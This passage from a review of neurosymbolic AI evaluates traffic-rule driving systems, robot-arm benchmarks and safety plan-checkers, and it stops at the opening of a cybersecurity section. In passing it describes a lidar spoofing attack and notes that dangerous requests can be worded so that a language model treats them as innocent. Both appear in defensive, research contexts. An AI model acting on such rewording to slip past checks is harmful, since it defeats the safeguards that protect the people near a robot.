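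Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 2,123 conversations about dashcam videos from the BDD-X dataset and 685 about multi-camera scenes from DriveLM. They used 35 rules for BDD-X and 29 for DriveLM, some of them based on the California Driver Handbook. The table gives the share of correct actions and the share that broke a traffic rule. All four versions of the system use an improved training loss for numbers.

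| Version | BDD-X: correct | BDD-X: violations | DriveLM: correct | DriveLM: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.9% | 8.4% | 63.2% | 1.5% |
| With rules | 63.0% | not given | 66.9% | not given |
| With similar past drives | 91.0% | 5.9% | 74.0% | 1.0% |
| With past drives and rules | 92.2% | 4.5% | 74.6% | 0.75% |

In the full system, the rules removed about a quarter of the remaining violations on each dataset, but the absolute numbers are small. If the DriveLM rate covers all 685 conversations, the rules prevented about two violations on that dataset.

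The larger gain came from giving the model similar past drives as examples, and this also depended on symbols. Accuracy on BDD-X was 59.9% when the search for similar drives used only video and control signals, and 91.0% when it also used symbols such as "stop sign". But eight of the twenty symbols describe what the car has just been doing, such as slowing down or turning left, so part of the gain may come from recorded motion rather than from a better understanding of the scene.

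The rules were of little use without the model. When the logic network did not receive the model's proposal, accuracy fell to 49.9% on BDD-X and 38.8% on DriveLM. Traffic rules exclude some actions but rarely leave only one. A red light, for example, forbids accelerating but does not determine whether the car should brake now or roll a little further.

### Rules as part of training

Other researchers use rules to train the driving model and leave them out of the finished system. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned parts of the British Highway Code into three checks, on speed, following distance and giving way. Their vision-language-action model first learned to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. In a second stage, it proposed four throttle and steering commands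 for each image. A simple motion model projected each command a short time ahead, and a rule program rewarded those that passed the checks. The reward also penalized departures from the demonstrated driving.

The test used about 3,600 simulator images that were not in the training data, and the model's commands were not carried out. The model passed 92.9% of checks after imitation training and 97.6% after the second stage, which trained it with rules. Speeding fell from 4% of the relevant images to none, and following too closely fell from 12.7% to 10.1%. After the second stage, the model slowed down in every case where it had to give way, whereas after imitation alone it had slowed down in none.

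These figures are less conclusive than they look because the same checks were used to compute both the reward and the score. The checks also relied on symbols produced by a second vision-language model. If that model misses a pedestrian, the rule about giving way does not apply, and the image counts as neither a pass nor a violation.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules. The second stage involved further imitation, and the average steering error fell from 18.7% to 5.4%. Dagda and colleagues retrained the model leaving out one rule at a time, but never all three at once. They conclude that each rule mainly affects the behaviour it covers, but their results only partly support this. Violations of the giving-way rule rose from 0 to 6.1% when that rule was left out of the reward, and to 5.4% when only the speed rule was left out.

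The result for icy roads, where compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%, seems the most relevant to changed surroundings. However, Dagda and colleagues collected their data in clear and rainy weather, and the second model supplied the label "icy", so some of these roads may only have been wet. The motion model also leaves out tyre slip. The driving model has learned to go slower in scenes that the second model labels icy, but this does not show that it could stop on ice.

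Gao and colleagues used rule-based planners as teachers. While these planners drove in simulation, a program recorded, for each decision, which safety limits applied, which manoeuvres the planners considered and why they rejected some. A vision-language-action model then learned to write such a record before giving its path. The dataset has 520 scenarios, of which 15% (about 78) were for testing. When the model learned from the detailed records, the share of paths that missed the target by too much fell from 8.3% to 6.4% with three cameras and from 10.1% to 6.0% with eight.

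Since every version learned the same target paths, this comparison isolates the effect of the records better than Dagda and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the rules. But those paths came from the rule-based planner, so the result shows only that the model copied the planner more closely. A closed-loop test is needed to show whether it would drive as well as the planner or better.

### A closed-loop test with traffic signs

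Smirnova and colleagues added 34 traffic signs to a simulator, each with a program that detects violations. They designed the scenes so that obeying the sign requires a decision. In some, the shortest route leads through a forbidden street. In others, a convoy on the main road sets off just as the vehicle reaches the junction where it must give way. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so a vehicle that never moves fails every scene.

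In 5,800 test scenes, the standard planners succeeded only 2.9% to 9.0% of the time. They included learned planners and a rule-based one, the Intelligent Driver Model, whose rules keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Gao and colleagues note that rule-based planners have remained competitive in other closed-loop tests, but explicit rules help only in situations they cover, and distance rules do not cover one-way streets. Each scene was designed to provoke a violation, so the low scores do not show how often the planners commit violations in ordinary traffic.

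Smirnova and colleagues then added hand-written limits, such as hard braking before a stop line, to eight planners. They ran these planners in 23,200 training scenes and kept the best drives that obeyed the sign. After fine-tuning on these drives, a learned planner called PlanT-2 succeeded in 72.3% of the test scenes, up from 5.9%.

This is by far the largest gain in an overall score in these experiments, and it came in a test where the vehicle's actions affected what it faced next. But the fine-tuned planner also received new inputs for the signs, which the standard version lacked, so the gain reflects both information about the signs and training to obey them. The simulator supplied the signs directly, rather than through a camera that might misread them. After training, no rule program enforced the rules. More than a quarter of the scenes still ended in a violation or short of the destination.

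### Comparing scene graphs from two sensors

Rules can also check what a vehicle perceives. Many vehicles combine a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) studies an attack that moves an object in the lidar data straight towards or away from the vehicle. A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so the moved object still lines up with the camera image. An attacker can shift a car's apparent position by more than 40 metres this way while its outline overlaps the camera's detection by over 90%, and an ordinary consistency check raises no alarm.

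Hallyburton and Pajic's system builds a scene graph from each sensor. It uses a foundation model to extract relations such as "in front of" from the camera image, and simple geometric rules to compute relations from the lidar data. In the CARLA scene they present in detail, with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the two graphs matched before the attack. After the attack moved the van, the graphs differed in the relation between the van and the truck.

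This experiment tests manipulated sensor data, which the other experiments leave out, but one detailed scene cannot show how often the method would detect an attack or how often unmanipulated sensors disagree. The foundation model may misjudge which of two distant vehicles is nearer, and the system would then report an attack that had not happened. A small shift that leaves all the relations unchanged could go unnoticed.

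### Moving a system to another country

Being able to edit a rule instead of retraining should give hybrid systems their clearest advantage with traffic law, but the experiments offer only limited support for this idea.

In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, the LLaDA system searched the local driving handbook for relevant passages, and a language model used them to revise the plan. For the planner trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, this reduced the average error from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Such small changes could mean that the handbook hardly helped, or that a test on recordings could not detect the benefit.

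*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests knowledge of local rules more directly. It contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes from six countries, in which the right answer depends on the local law. The questions do not name the country, so a model has to infer it from signs, number plates and road markings. Ma and colleagues tested nine vision-language models and found that every open-source model's accuracy on the same kind of task differed by tens of percentage points between countries. They attribute most of the errors to missing knowledge of local rules, not to misread pictures.

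Adding the relevant rule to the question closed much of the gap. But when Ma and colleagues supplied a rule that did not match the scene, or put the right one in a long document covering several countries, accuracy fell sharply. The models applied the text without checking it against the picture. In a real vehicle, satellite positioning identifies the country, which should make this mistake rarer, although an outdated rule database could still cause it.

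Ma and colleagues also trained the rules into a model. One copy of the model answered questions with the handbook, and a second copy learned to give the same answers without it. The trained model was at least as accurate as the original model with the rule supplied, and it was less affected by irrelevant rules. Retraining therefore did at least as well as editing in this test, but with editing a new law can take effect the same day. The rule was also supplied as text, which a neural model had to interpret. A separate rule program would not misinterpret its own rules, though it might receive the wrong symbols.

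Purely neural planners have handled a change in driving side in several ways. After adaptation with the method of *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, all four vehicles in the Boston case kept right and reached their goals. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) describes a less demanding retraining method, which mirrors American images left to right and then fine-tunes the steering model on Australian motorways. In *TerraZero* (2026), a planner trained only on American maps needed no adaptation to drive in Singapore, where it scored 0.747 for realism, against 0.748 for a planner whose training had included Singapore.

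However, changing which side of the road cars drive on is a poor test of whether editing rules works better than retraining, because a planner can infer the correct side from the layout and direction of the lanes, as the one in *TerraZero* apparently did. A stronger test, which none of these experiments includes, would change only a rule that the lanes do not reveal, such as whether the law allows a turn at a red light. It would then compare an edited rule program with a retrained network in closed loop.

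Most rules may not need editing for use in other countries. Smirnova and colleagues compared their 34 signs, taken from Russian traffic law, with those of six other countries and found equivalents for between 84% (France) and 100% (Turkey). But the signs can look different, so an engineer who uses the rule program unchanged in France may still have to retrain the network that recognises them.

### Familiar and changed conditions

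The table compares the conditions of the main experiments. "None" means the researchers did not deliberately change the weather, place, sensors or law between training and test.

| Experiment | Symbolic part | Test | Without → with the symbolic part | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Weighted traffic rules | 2,123 recorded cases (BDD-X) | Violations 5.9% → 4.5% | None |
| Dagda and colleagues | Three checks in the reward | About 3,600 simulator images | Checks passed 92.9% → 97.6% | None |
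| Gao and colleagues | Records of planners' decisions | About 78 simulated scenarios | Misses 8.3% → 6.4% (three cameras) | None |
| Smirnova and colleagues | Sign rules in the training drives | 5,800 closed-loop scenes | Success 5.9% → 72.3% | New street maps |
| Hallyburton and Pajic | Scene graphs from two sensors | One scene in detail | Attack hidden → attack visible | Manipulated lidar |
| *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* | Local handbook | Recordings from Boston | Error 0.63 → 0.62 metres | Country |
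| Ma and colleagues | Text of the local rule | 5,053 questions | Much of the gap between countries recovered | Country |

The first three gains appeared only on familiar kinds of data. They are consistent with the idea that rules help a model in new conditions, but they do not test it. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova and colleagues used separate maps for training and testing, and the gain carried over to new places. However, all the maps came from Moscow, and training included every type of sign in the test. The result is good evidence that a planner can learn to obey known signs on unfamiliar streets, but it does not show whether the planner can obey unfamiliar signs.

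The best evidence on changes in law is that giving a model the right rule helps it answer questions. These experiments include no comparable result for weather. Dagda and colleagues' experiment had rain in both training and testing, and the label "icy" is doubtful, so the experiments do not show whether rules help a network handle snow or fog that was absent from its training.

### Causes of failure

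Correct rules fail when applied to wrong symbols. Ma and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a large vision-language model to extract facts from each scene for their questions. Although they gave the model the country, the handbook and the correct positions of the objects, a check found that 11% of the resulting questions were incorrect. The most common cause was a misjudged traffic light or signal, which accounted for 42% of the failures. These percentages measure errors in the questions, not accidents, and are approximate because the check relied on another language model, which agreed with human experts 91% of the time.

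Rules can also conflict. A sign may require at least 50 kilometres an hour while fog limits the speed to 40, or a van may have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through. Dagda and colleagues use the lowest of several speed limits. This settles any conflict between maximum speeds, but not between a maximum and a minimum. The weights in *SafeAuto* can settle any conflict, but two minor rules may then outweigh an important one. For example, two rules with weight 2 for accelerating outweigh one with weight 3 against it.

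A strict order of priority avoids this. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts British and American rules into four levels by how binding they are and, within each level, gives priority to the destination country's rules. Its example concerns vehicle design, not driving. Under a strict order, a trivial breach of a higher rule can outweigh a serious breach of a lower one. *DriveCombo* (2026) tests whether language models can reason about several traffic rules that apply at once, and keeps each country's rules separate. None of the driving experiments above measured how often a vehicle met conflicting rules or how well it resolved the conflicts.

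No list of rules covers every situation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, notes that most research formalises only part of traffic law, and that checking every combination of rules soon becomes impossible. In *SafeAuto*, Zhang and colleagues limited the logic network for BDD-X to the five most common facts about the surroundings. Accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 91.0% without a logic network and 92.2% with the full set of facts. The shorter list did not lower accuracy on DriveLM. An incomplete rule program can therefore be worse than none, because it overrules the model in cases that it does not describe properly.

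Systems that use traffic rules to predict how other vehicles will move can go wrong when drivers break those rules. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) proposes to reduce this problem with a learned confidence rating, which lowers a rule's influence on the prediction when the rule is badly written or a driver ignores it. A wrong rating could also weaken a correct rule.

Excessive caution is harder to measure, because braking more often may be what safety requires. Dagda and colleagues compared three training methods. The most compliant one braked in 38.7% of straight driving, against about 30% for the other two, and accelerated in 4% instead of 10%. It passed 97.6% of the checks, while the others passed 97.3% and 97.4%, a difference well within the variation between training runs, but it was better at giving way. The reward included nothing for reaching the destination, so only the imitation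 penalty discouraged needless braking. Because the test was open-loop, it could not show whether the vehicle would have held up traffic. The survey warns that overly strict vehicles could disrupt traffic, or that aggressive drivers could exploit them, but it gives no measurements.

Delay is the least studied cause. None of the studies above measured how a late answer affects driving. LLaDA calls a large language model twice for each new plan, and the LLaDA paper describes the method as too slow for closed-loop driving but gives no figure. Open-loop tests cannot show the effect of this delay, because the recording is paused until the model answers.

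## Experiments with robots

Tests of robot arms are usually closed-loop, in a simulator or with a real arm, so unlike most of the driving experiments, they can show whether a robot finishes a job. The jobs are small, such as stacking blocks or putting a bottle in a basket.

### A block puzzle

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a neurosymbolic robot with π0, a vision-language-action model whose weights are public. The task was a simulated version of the Towers of Hanoi, with blocks on three platforms instead of disks on pegs. The robot arm had to move a tower from the left platform to the right one, one block at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one. This takes at least seven moves with three blocks and at least 15 with four.

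In the neurosymbolic system, a detector estimates the blocks' positions from two cameras, a classical planner computes the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carry out each move. A classical planner needs a list of possible actions, each with *preconditions*, which must be true beforehand, and *effects*, which are true afterwards. For moving block $b$ from $x$ to $y$, a hand-written version would be

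$$\text{Preconditions: } \text{on}(b,x) \wedge \text{clear}(b) \wedge \text{clear}(y) \wedge \text{smaller}(b,y)$$

$$\text{Effects: } \text{on}(b,y) \wedge \text{clear}(x) \wedge \neg\text{on}(b,x) \wedge \neg\text{clear}(y)$$

where "clear" means that nothing is on top, and a platform counts as larger than any block. Nobody wrote these rules for the robot. A solver inferred its planning rules from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, none of which showed a solution to the puzzle.

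π0 learned from 300 demonstrations. Half were complete three-block solutions and half started from other legal positions. Duggan and colleagues trained two versions. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to work out the moves itself. The other received each step of a correct plan in turn, such as picking up the red block.

| | Neurosymbolic | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
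|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

On the same computer, training took 34 minutes for the neurosymbolic system and more than a day and a half for each version of π0. The times for π0 cover only adapting the model to the puzzle, not the much larger job of creating it.

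The neurosymbolic robot seems to have done better on the familiar three-block puzzle mainly because it was better at moving blocks, rather than because of its planner. The first row of the table nearly explains the gap. If each of the seven moves succeeds 99% of the time, the whole puzzle succeeds 0.99⁷ = 93% of the time. At 87% per move, the figure is 0.87⁷ = 38%. Both are close to the measured 95% and 34%. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute most of π0's failures to imprecise movements rather than to a wrong order of steps.

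With a success rate of 87% per move, π0 should have solved about 12% of its attempts at the four-block puzzle, but it solved none because it repeated the movements for three blocks. The smallest block goes to the right platform first with three blocks, but it has to go to the middle one with four. The version of π0 with a correct plan also carried the block towards the right, although its instruction named the middle platform. A planner is therefore not enough by itself, because the neural part has to follow the plan, and π0 often did not.

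### How far the puzzle favoured the planner

The Towers of Hanoi has several properties that make it close to ideal for a classical planner and that clearing a table in a care home lacks. The rules never change, a few kinds of fact describe every position, and the cameras can see everything that matters. There are also few legal arrangements, only 27 for three blocks and 81 for four.

The training also differed in ways that helped the symbolic side. People labelled the transitions between states in its demonstrations, and the solver used these labels to infer the rules. π0 was given neither the labels nor the rules. Duggan and colleagues also kept a default setting in π0's training software that suits a different kind of movement data, although they report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern. However, π0 had six times as many demonstrations, and they included the three-block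 puzzle itself.

A planner may not be the only way to cope with larger puzzles. In *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019), a neural network learned to solve the puzzle with up to 12 disks, which takes 4,095 moves, without failing in the reported tests. It could do this because its designers let it call its own program on a smaller tower, so that it moved all but the largest disk out of the way, moved the largest, and then moved the rest on top. This suggests that π0 lacked an explicit structure that carries over from small puzzles to large ones, which a classical planner can also supply.

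Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, presents the study as evidence for hybrids in general. A single puzzle and a single vision-language-action model can't support so broad a claim. Duggan and colleagues limit their conclusion to structured tasks, such as industrial assembly. The comparison is probably informative for assembly lines because, like the puzzle, they have known parts and a fixed order of steps.

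### Moved objects, cameras and wording

The most widely used benchmark for vision-language-action models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in barely visible changes to where the objects start, so a model can score well by repeating the movements it learned.

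Two newer benchmarks deliberately change the tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while varying one condition at a time. The table shows the success rates of three of these models and of a newer neural model from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
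| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 58.4% |

Progress has been uneven. ΔWAM almost eliminated the problem with the starting pose, but it handles a moved camera barely better than OpenVLA-OFT and a new layout much worse. Another recent model, ABot-M0, completed 80.0% of all 10,030 variants in *RoboSeed* (2026). It completed about 95% under changed lighting, but only 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% from a new starting pose.

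The "object layout" row combines extra objects on the table, which barely affected several of the models, with a displaced target, which affected them badly. Much of the robustness to changes in lighting comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, close to the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks.

The scores for wording are the most misleading, because rewording an instruction doesn't affect a robot that ignores it. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object. Rewording tests user robustness in the sense used here, so a benchmark that only rewords requests can give a high score for user robustness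 to a model that has none.

Zhou and colleagues found more examples of the same behavior. When they removed the salad dressing bottle and told a model to pick it up, the model still reached for the bottle's usual spot. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. It could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but failed when one instruction combined them. Models with success rates above 90% on LIBERO often dropped to zero on the changed tasks.

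### Hybrids under the same changes

In *NS-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a hybrid with the same neural model without its symbolic part, one of the few such comparisons on these changes. A fixed grammar splits an instruction such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer and close it" into steps: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer, close the drawer. A pointer marks the current step, and the neural model receives that step along with the full instruction. The pointer advances only if a small network estimates that the step is complete and the gripper's state satisfies a rule. After a "pick" step, for example, the gripper must be closed with its fingers still apart, which means it is holding something.

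All the models in the comparison learned from only five demonstrations per task, so their scores are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| What changed | Neural model alone | NS-VLA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 76.5% | 5.3 |
| Camera position | 50.8% | 53.4% | 2.6 |
| Robot's starting pose | 19.4% | 23.1% | 3.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 48.6% | 56.2% | 7.6 |
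| Lighting | 58.8% | 71.3% | 12.5 |
| Background | 55.8% | 59.7% | 3.9 |
| Image noise | 42.9% | 55.0% | 12.1 |
| Object layout | 48.4% | 51.6% | 3.2 |
| All changes together | 45.4% | 51.8% | 6.4 |

The hybrid, NS-VLA, did better in every row, and its lead over the 1,200 changed tasks is too large to be due to chance. But it is not much more robust by the standard of *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark that measures how far each model falls from its own score under normal conditions. The neural model lost 25.8 points and NS-VLA lost 24.7, so NS-VLA's lead grew only slightly when conditions changed, from 5.3 points to 6.4.

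The grammar helped with rewording, as expected, because different sentences can produce the same steps. Oddly, though, the largest gains came with lighting and image noise, which a list of steps does not directly address. Those gains probably come from the way Zhu and colleagues trained the neural part.

Their ablations, on 500 attempts at long tasks, support the same conclusion. The full system succeeded in 40.6% of attempts, compared with 39.0% without the gripper rule, 38.0% without the tracked plan, and 28.2% without a final stage of practice in the simulator. Removing the step-by-step instructions from both training and use reduced success to zero, but this is probably one failed run and not the usual level, so it isn't decisive evidence for the plan. The neural model's results varied widely between training runs, averaging 29.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.6 points.

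Zhu and colleagues also tested both systems on a real robot arm, with 100 attempts each and the objects in random positions. The hybrid succeeded 60 times and the neural model 40 times. The hybrid's success rate was 20 percentage points higher both on tasks that combine picking up and placing and on tasks that only require picking something up (22 successes in 30 against 16). The hybrid is designed to behave exactly like a neural model with the same parameters on one-step tasks, so its advantage on the pick-up tasks must come from training or chance. The same could be true of part of its advantage on the other tasks. The test did not vary the lighting, camera or wording.

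*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system with a separate planner that interprets the request, so the part that moves the arm never receives the user's wording. Rewording the request left the success rate at 88.6%, but moving the camera reduced it to 9.8%. As one would expect, the planner protects against variation in phrasing but not against changes in the camera's view.

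Explicit symbols can help robots handle moved objects if the symbols include the objects' positions. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) gives a small neural controller a list of the objects in the scene, with the type, position and orientation of each. The system has no planner or rules, so it is only loosely a hybrid. Its average success rate on LIBERO-PRO was 72%, compared with 53% for π0.5, the best published vision-language-action model in the comparison. Where objects had moved or the task had changed, it averaged 55%, while six earlier models averaged between 0% and 11%.

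One experiment shows that the controller uses the list. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in it but left the camera images unchanged, success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This illustrates the symbol-grounding problem, because the robot could still see where everything was but acted on the wrong symbols. Under normal test conditions the list was very accurate, with the detector finding 99.5% of the objects and a typical error of less than 3 millimetres. However, the detector had learned from labels that the simulator supplied, and these are not available in a real kitchen.

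The comparison with earlier models does not isolate the effect of the list, because Singh and Kanjilal also rearranged the training scenes at random and generated about 130,000 new demonstrations. Their system's lowest score in any single test came when the objects' appearance was changed in one of the four groups of tasks, and appearance is the only kind of variation they left out of the training data. They also report only one training run. Their system scored 52% on changed tasks, compared with 1% for π0.5 in the benchmark's public ranking, but part of this lead depends on how π0.5 was evaluated. An independent re-evaluation that used the same source of instructions as Singh and Kanjilal gave π0.5 a score of 26%.

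### Rules that check a robot's plan

A success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that drops a glass on someone's foot from one that never moves, because both fail the task. None of the tests above counted dangerous actions. To prevent them, a designer can add a program that checks each plan against safety rules before the robot carries it out.

The rules have to apply to places the designer has never visited, so they start out general, for example "do not leave objects in front of an exit". The program then looks up the exits in the robot's current map or scene graph. If the care home has a terrace door, the concrete rule becomes

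$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{put down} \wedge \text{at terrace door})$$

and a plan to park the laundry basket there fails the check. If the staff later open a different exit, the program has to produce a new concrete rule from an updated map. With an old map it would approve a plan that blocks the new exit.

This kind of check helps against people who try to make a robot do harm. They may be able to word a dangerous request so that a language model treats it as innocent, but the check applies to the planned steps, not to the wording. It helps less if the same language model also supplies the facts about the scene, because a false fact can make a dangerous step look permissible.

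The rarer dangerous requests are, the more harmless plans a safety check rejects for each dangerous one it stops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a check stops 95% of dangerous plans and wrongly rejects 3% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, then among 100,000 requests the check stops 95 of the 100 dangerous plans and rejects about 3,000 harmless ones. If half the requests in a test of the same size were dangerous, the check would stop 47,500 dangerous plans and reject only 1,500 harmless ones, so the wrong rejections would seem like a minor problem.

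The gripper rule in NS-VLA is much simpler and checks progress instead of safety, but Zhu and colleagues measured its effect. With the rule, 68.2% of the pointer's moves to a new step were soon followed by the corresponding event in the simulator, such as the bowl arriving in the drawer, compared with 23.2% without it. The rule uses only the state of the gripper, so a dirty camera cannot affect it, but a robot that has picked up a bottle instead of a bowl still passes the check.

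### Stronger models and classical planners

One objection is that language models keep improving, and a good enough model will plan correctly without a symbolic program. Results from the block puzzle partly support this. Duggan and colleagues showed three models pictures of the starting position and the goal, explained the rules, and asked for a list of moves. Two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, produced no valid plan in 50 attempts. GPT-5 produced 42 plans of the shortest possible length and eight invalid ones, taking about a minute per plan. Later models would probably make fewer mistakes.

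These figures may overstate how well GPT-5 plans, because solutions to the Towers of Hanoi are easy to find in print and a model can reproduce one from memory. Giving the objects and actions meaningless names while keeping the rules would help distinguish planning from recall. A classical planner would compute the same plan, but a model that relies on memory should do worse. Duggan and colleagues used the familiar version of the puzzle. Their test may also understate GPT-5's planning, since some of its eight failures could have come from misreading the pictures.

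The objection is much stronger for finding a plan than for checking that it is valid. To check a seven-move plan, a program starts from the initial position, tests the preconditions of the first move, applies its effects, and repeats this for each later move until it reaches the goal or a forbidden move. This takes a fraction of a second and does not depend on how the plan was produced. With the right rules and starting position, the program would have caught all eight of GPT-5's invalid plans, and the model could then have tried again. If its errors were independent, two attempts would both fail only 2.6% of the time, but the model may well fail again on an arrangement it has already failed on.

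If no plan exists, a program can also prove this by searching all 27 arrangements, but a language model's failure to find a plan is not proof. A stronger model produces fewer invalid plans, but someone still has to identify them.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the work between the model and the planner differently. A vision-language model looks around a simulated home, collects the few facts that the task requires, and writes them down as a planning problem. A search program then solves it. This succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld, another simulator, depending on model size. Models that acted directly on what they saw, or reasoned in words first, did much worse at every size. The narrow range suggests that model size matters little once a planner does the searching. But these simulators largely leave out the difficulty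 of gripping things, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a real arm would do.

Other results suggest that much of the benefit comes from dividing a task into steps, whether or not a symbolic program does it. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a language model plans the steps and a vision-language-action model carries them out. The vision-language-action model alone succeeded in 50.0% of 800 attempts from LIBERO-PRO, with swapped objects or changed tasks. Adding an untrained planner with 9 billion parameters lowered the success rate to 18.1%. Training the planner on the recorded work of a larger model raised the rate to 65.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.0%. An untrained planner three times the size reached 57.9% without stored notes about the tasks.

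These gains support the objection, because no classical planner was used. However, the smaller model may already have picked up facts about the test tasks. The test follows the protocol of *Harness VLA* (2026), in which an agent first explores each changed task once and stores what it finds. The larger model in *AgenticRoboRL* had such a memory, and the smaller model learned from the larger one's attempts.

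The boundary between the two sides is also less clear than the objection suggests. In *RHO* (2026), a language model controls the robot by writing ordinary code. It had no training on LIBERO, yet it succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 attempts on LIBERO-PRO, while two of the vision-language-action models in the comparison almost never succeeded. Code is explicit and readable, and a checker can inspect it before the robot moves. Under the broad definition of neurosymbolic AI, a language model that writes a program and passes it to an interpreter is a hybrid. If stronger models work this way, they will still use symbols but will write them themselves.

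### Recurring failures

A *predicate* is a kind of fact that a symbolic program can represent, such as "clear" or "smaller" in the block puzzle. If a predicate is missing, the program cannot take that fact into account. In *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, Thierauf and Scheutz describe this as a well-known weakness of symbolic systems, which need a fixed set of facts in advance and struggle with anything new. Scheutz also worked on the block-puzzle study. If one of the blocks in that puzzle had been slippery, the rules above could not have expressed this, and the planner would have kept proposing the same move. Thierauf and Scheutz propose that the robot build its own simulation of the new situation and explore there until it can extend its symbols.

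NS-VLA has a vocabulary of seven actions: pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push. It has no action for wiping a table, for example. When the grammar cannot split an instruction, the neural model receives it whole, so the robot can still attempt the task, but without the benefit of a plan. The grammar can also miss part of an instruction that it does cover. In one example, someone asked the robot to place the bowl in the drawer and "make sure its closed". The resulting plan had steps for picking up and placing the bowl, but none for closing the drawer. The robot closed it anyway, because the neural model had also received the full sentence. A stricter hybrid, whose controller receives only the plan, would have left the drawer open.

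Wrong preconditions are harder to notice. If the solver in the block puzzle had failed to infer the rule about sizes, the planner would have found a solution in five moves instead of seven, by briefly stacking the middle block on the smallest one. A checker that used the same incomplete rules would have approved it. A precondition can also be too strict. If every demonstration placed blocks on bare platforms, the solver might infer that stacking is impossible. The planner would then report that the puzzle has no solution, which is correct under the inferred rules but false for the real puzzle.

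In these experiments, robots most often fail by carrying out a correct plan badly. Given a perfect plan, π0 solved no puzzles. The neurosymbolic robot's success rate fell from 95% to 78% when the number of moves rose from seven to 15. A failure rate of 0.7% per move would account for the first figure and 1.6% for the second, so individual moves may also have been less reliable in the larger puzzle. To complete 15 moves with 95% reliability, a robot needs a success rate of 99.7% per move. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) names four connected mechanisms that can build up over long tasks: symbols tied to the wrong things, errors passed from one subtask to the next, movements that gradually drift from what the plan requires, and risks from physical contact.

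A robot can recover from some of these errors if it keeps checking where it is in the plan. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a design for this, with clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments as test cases. A graph records which steps depend on which others, and a memory stores the completed steps with the images that show them. This protects against repeating or skipping a step. The design depends on the robot recognising from the images that a step has failed, so the robot would still move on to the next step if an instrument looked correctly placed but lay a centimetre off.

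## Benchmarks and competitions in cybersecurity

Intruders react to a system's defences, unlike the changes in the driving and robot experiments, which researchers chose and which did not respond to the system. If the company that runs the delivery vans blocks one way into its control room's network, an intruder will look for another. A defence can therefore stop working because its earlier success led intruders to change their methods.

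A tool's average score on a fixed list of flaws is weak evidence of how well it protects against an intruder who searches for the flaws it misses. Suppose a tool has a 78% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others. If control-room software has ten flaws, the tool finds all ten only 8% of the time (0.78¹⁰), and an intruder may need just one. The tool is still useful, because the intruder first has to discover a flaw that it missed.

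Attacks on computers can also do physical damage. *RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) cites the Stuxnet malware and the attack that blacked out part of Ukraine's power grid. It notes that ordinary fault-tolerance methods assume engineers know how parts can fail. A coordinated attack can make several devices fail together, in a combination that would hardly occur by accident.

### Tracing data through a program

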